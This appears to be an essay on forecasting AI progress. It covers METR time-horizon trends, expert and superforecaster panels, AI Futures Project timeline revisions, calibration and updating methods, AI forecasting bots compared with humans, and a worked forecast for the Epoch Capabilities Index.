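| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Recent models had been improving faster than earlier ones, but the panelists' medians almost exactly match the older, slower rate of improvement. The panelists may never have done this calculation.

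A forecaster who uses a trend also has to decide which stretch of it to extend. Todd forecast six hours and thought in October that this was on track. Todd's earlier forecasts had compromised between the old rate and the faster one, which was natural when there was only a year of data for the faster rate. Todd stopped compromising by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since, though this is one person's account of a few questions.

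Checking a measured trend also restrains people who expect a leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that a huge increase in reinforcement learning could take METR's 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. The horizon didn't reach eight hours by then. It had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up without a leap.

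Turning a date into a growth rate is an easy way to catch mistakes. The LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Going from the experts' own forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings. Even if AI got there at the start of 2030, each doubling would take about 29 months, four times as long as at the slower historical rate. Medians from two questions need not describe any one person's beliefs, and some panelists may have doubted that METR could keep measuring such long tasks. But an expert who held both views would need a reason to expect progress to slow that sharply, starting in a few months.

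### Taking the median of many forecasts

Combining forecasts works because some people guess too high and others too low. The mistakes partly cancel, but only to the extent that they differ. Suppose every forecaster in a group is too low by the same amount *b*, and each also makes an independent error with a typical size of *s*. The typical error of the average of *N* forecasts is then

√(b² + s²/N)

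If *b* is 10 points and *s* is 20, one forecaster is typically off by 22 points. The average of 25 forecasts is typically off by 10.8, and the average of 100 by 10.2. The error stays above 10 however large the group is. A median is less sensitive to extreme answers than an average, but it can't remove a shared bias either.

The evidence that medians help is mostly general, such as the gain in accuracy across all subjects in the 2022 tournament. Medians help less when groups make similar forecasts, as they did on the AI questions. Experts and superforecasters both expected too little AI progress in 2022, and in 2026 all three LEAP groups gave forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours. Combining groups adds little information when they have read the same news and share the same doubts.

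A group's accuracy also depends on who is in it. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems (bots) compete with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Roughly speaking, the large team gave the actual outcomes 11% less probability than the professionals did, while the small team gave them almost the same probability.

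Choosing people by their record should therefore help, provided that the record comes from similar questions.

A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from the uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. If "variation" here means variance, the usual measure, the panel's full spread is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's own range. Someone who combines the panel's median with one expert's range will be overconfident.

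### Widening the range

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, tested directly for overconfidence. He asked readers of his website to make forecasts about AI and say how sure they were, then compared their confidence with what happened. Most respondents were overconfident. This evidence is specific to AI, but the respondents were volunteers and their forecasts were all judged against the same outcomes.

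AI Digest's survey about 2025 suggests how much forecasters should widen their ranges. Only 58% of the 80% ranges for revenue contained the result. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, those ranges should have been 1.6 times as wide. By the same calculation, the Cybench ranges should have been 1.2 times as wide, and the SWE-bench Verified ranges could have been slightly narrower. Three questions are too few to establish a general multiplier, but 1.6 is a reasonable upper figure for someone with no forecasting record.

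The logarithmic score gives a reason to prefer ranges that are a little too wide. With a bell-shaped forecast, the average penalty is 0.45 bits per question when the range is 1.6 times too narrow and 0.24 bits when it is 1.6 times too wide. When the factor is 2, the penalties are 1.16 and 0.46 bits.

Forecasters need to widen ranges by multiplication when the quantity grows by a constant factor. A range of 2 to 6 hours has a center of about 3.5 hours, with the bottom found by dividing by 1.7 and the top by multiplying by 1.7. Making the range 1.6 times as wide on a logarithmic scale gives 1.4 to 8.3 hours. If the record is already 1.5 hours, the forecaster can cut off everything below that, which leaves nearly all the extra width at the top.

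Widening doesn't cure bias, so a forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction should move the center first.

People with the same evidence can still choose forecast ranges of very different widths. In August 2026 three members of AI Futures Project forecast when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Eli Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead deliberately widened his range. His result from the group's model was a nearly 90% chance of an automated coder by 2035, which felt too confident to him, so he lowered it to 80%.

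### Structured disagreement

Debate should help if people disagree because they have seen different evidence. The 2022 tournament was an attempt to test this. According to Hadshar, participants deliberated in four stages over four months. Few changed their minds, and the two groups still disagreed widely about the danger from AI at the end.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried adversarial collaboration, a more focused method, with its 22 "concerned" and "skeptical" participants. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. Neither side moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one point of the 20-percentage-point gap between their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100.

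The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the skeptical group gave 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, which was not clear from the figures for 2100.

Both projects were mainly about AI catastrophe, so they are weaker evidence about arguments over next year's capabilities. Those arguments are settled sooner, and people may give way more easily when they expect to see the answer. A more modest use of the method is to ask people in advance what a result would mean. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on research tasks by 2027.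 People who record such answers can't easily decide afterwards that the result was unimportant, which is also the advantage of a bet with fixed criteria.

### Scheduled public revision

AI Futures Project has the most detailed public record of changing forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland saw a 50% chance of AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

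| Latest forecast as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the authors published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but both of their medians were already later. Newspapers still reported the new, later dates as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. Some articles compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change.

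The forecast dates did move later during 2025, though. Lifland cited corrections to the group's forecasting model and METR's finding that AI had slowed down experienced programmers. At the end of the year, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A large part of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then.

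In 2026 the forecasts shortened again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon had fallen from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of new measurements. He had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, so more than a third of the revision could come from his impression of one model.

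By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. The group estimated the date in three ways, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and got similar answers. The same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. AI Futures Project acknowledges that they could have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

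The biggest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That implies a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, and even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of one so large by then had been less than 4%.

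### Good updating or overreaction?

Expectations in the wider field swung in the same way. Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines became popular in the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models appeared, and how by the end of the year timelines were even longer than before those models. Yet the time horizon METR measures was growing faster in 2025 than it had before. People who lengthened their timelines that year were reacting to something other than that trend, such as the lack of a sudden jump in capabilities.

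A swing doesn't by itself show a mistake, because good forecasters also change their minds when they get surprising news. But they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, since they could make that change immediately. For a yes-or-no question, this has a consequence that anyone can measure. If a forecaster starts at probability *p* and updates well until the question resolves, then on average

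sum of the squared changes = p(1 − p)

If a forecaster's starting probability p is 20%, the squares of their changes should add up to p(1 − p), or 0.16, on average. Suppose they go up to 40%, back to 20%, up to 40% and back to 20%. Each move adds 0.04, so their total is already 0.16, but they are no closer to an answer. Across many questions, totals well above p(1 − p) indicate overreaction, while totals well below it, usually with long runs of changes in one direction, indicate that a forecaster moves too little each time.

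This test needs probabilities for a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, but AI Futures Project has mostly recorded median dates. The dates still give some hints. All five of Lifland's recorded changes from 2021 to April 2025 brought AGI closer, which suggests he was updating too slowly. Since then, both men's forecasts have moved later and then earlier again, as they would if the 2025 revisions had been too large.

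Some of the lengthening in 2025 can also be explained by the passage of time. If a forecaster always gives AGI the same chance of arriving in the next twelve months, their median date moves a year later for every year that passes without it. That could account for about one of the three and a half years by which Kokotajlo's median moved between January 2025 and January 2026.

There is a good case for the November revision. The forecasters took their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The size of the change follows from beliefs they had already published, so it can't be attributed to alarm. The weak point is METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. The model had also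 given the observed figure less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong in ways that filtering can't fix, and the forecasters say they don't yet know why it failed.

Scoring the old and new forecasts against the same events will be the best test. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, the January 2026 forecasts will look better than the November ones.

The LEAP panel moved much less. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, nine months earlier, about where AI's impact by 2040 will rank on a ten-level scale of technologies. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About 74% of participants stayed within one level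 of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

Asking the same people the same question is better than comparing interviews, because it rules out changes in wording or membership. But this question is about social impact, and slow adoption could justify a small revision even if capabilities had improved rapidly. LEAP's new question about AGI will be more useful once the institute repeats it. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047, so they no longer expect slower progress than the experts.

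### Forecasts by AI systems

An AI forecaster is usually a leading language model with extra software that makes it search for evidence, consider several angles and combine many answers. Its advantage is the amount of work it can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take a skilled person a week. A year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, though he warns that the bots' high places in recent Metaculus cups are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

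In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system on the institute's own test, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The system ranked above them on the half of the questions that came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half were generated from data on subjects such as conflict, economics and share prices. The overall result means the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every year.

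Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had raised that problem months earlier in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It criticized a February post about LEAP that called superforecasters the most "bullish" group because their median date for AI beating their benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment pointed out that many of the superforecasters had also said an early win would mean little, because the human baseline was frozen and many questions rewarded access to data more than judgment. One superforecaster noted that if enough systems are tested, one will eventually win by luck.

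Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the old baseline as a caveat. Another part of the criticism was soon out of date. In February the superforecasters' error on market questions was about a third lower than the nearest AI system's, but by July Cassi's system had passed them. Even the group that expected this soonest was probably too slow. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who simply extended the trend lines had long predicted 2026 or 2027.

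Metaculus has a cleaner comparison, because its professionals and bots answer the same new questions at about the same time.

| Tournament | Score of the top bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals were still ahead in the summer, but their lead was far too small to rule out chance, as Wilson says. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

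None of these headline results shows how well AI systems forecast AI progress. The Metaculus tournaments include some questions about AI, but many of those concern companies and laws, and the published comparison doesn't score the AI questions separately. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer because its task is predicting benchmark scores from a description of the test. That requires judging how hard a test is for a model, which is only part of forecasting how fast models will improve.

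*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes a direct test in which several models predicted benchmark scores for dates in 2026 and 2027, after the study's April 2026 cutoff. All the models expected further gains, but they disagreed widely about their size, especially for systems using tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Once those dates pass, anyone can compare the predictions with a trend line.

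One reason to wait for that comparison is that Metaculus, in its standard instructions, reminds its own bots that the world usually changes slowly and that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is sound advice for most of the tournament's questions, but on AI benchmarks it would encourage the mistake that superforecasters made in 2022.

### A worked forecast

Forecasters can use the best-supported corrections to predict the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2027. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026.

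**Fixing the criteria** Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds new results, so the question should replace "a score of 200" with "26 points above Claude Fable 5.2" on whatever version of the index is current on December 31, 2027.

**Start from the trend.** The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but by 20 points between January and November 2026, or about 24 a year. There are three sensible ways to extend this:

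- Treat the latest score as a temporary lead over the long-run line, which reaches 182 at the end of 2027.
- Start from 174 and add 14 points a year, which gives 190.
- Start from 174 and add 24 points a year, which gives 201.

**Taking the median** gives 190. In August, AI Futures Project was using a current rate of 15 points a year, which gives 191 from the same starting point. These estimates all rely on the same index, so their agreement is weak evidence against a shared bias. Taking the median could also repeat Todd's mistake of compromising with an older, slower rate.

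**Widening the range.** The three estimates run from 8 points below the median to 11 above it. If we treat that as a first guess at an 80% range and make it 1.6 times as wide, it becomes 177 to 208. If the upper half of that range follows a bell curve, the chance of reaching 200 is about 23%.

One correction is to find a question that people with different views would answer differently. Someone who thinks AI has doubled the pace of its own development should expect the best score to rise about 28 points a year and reach 192 by the end of June 2027. Someone who thinks the older rate will return should expect 183 by then.

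**Schedule the revision.** The forecaster can decide now what each result in June would do to the 23%.

| Best score on June 30, 2027 | Chance of this result | Revised chance of 200 by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 183 or lower | 50% | 5% |
| 184 to 191 | 35% | 25% |
| 192 or higher | 15% | 75% |

The probabilities in the table are judgments, but they have to be consistent with each other. Averaging the revised chances, weighted by how likely each one is, gives 22.5%, almost the same as today's forecast. If the average were 40%, the forecaster would already expect to revise upward and should do so now.
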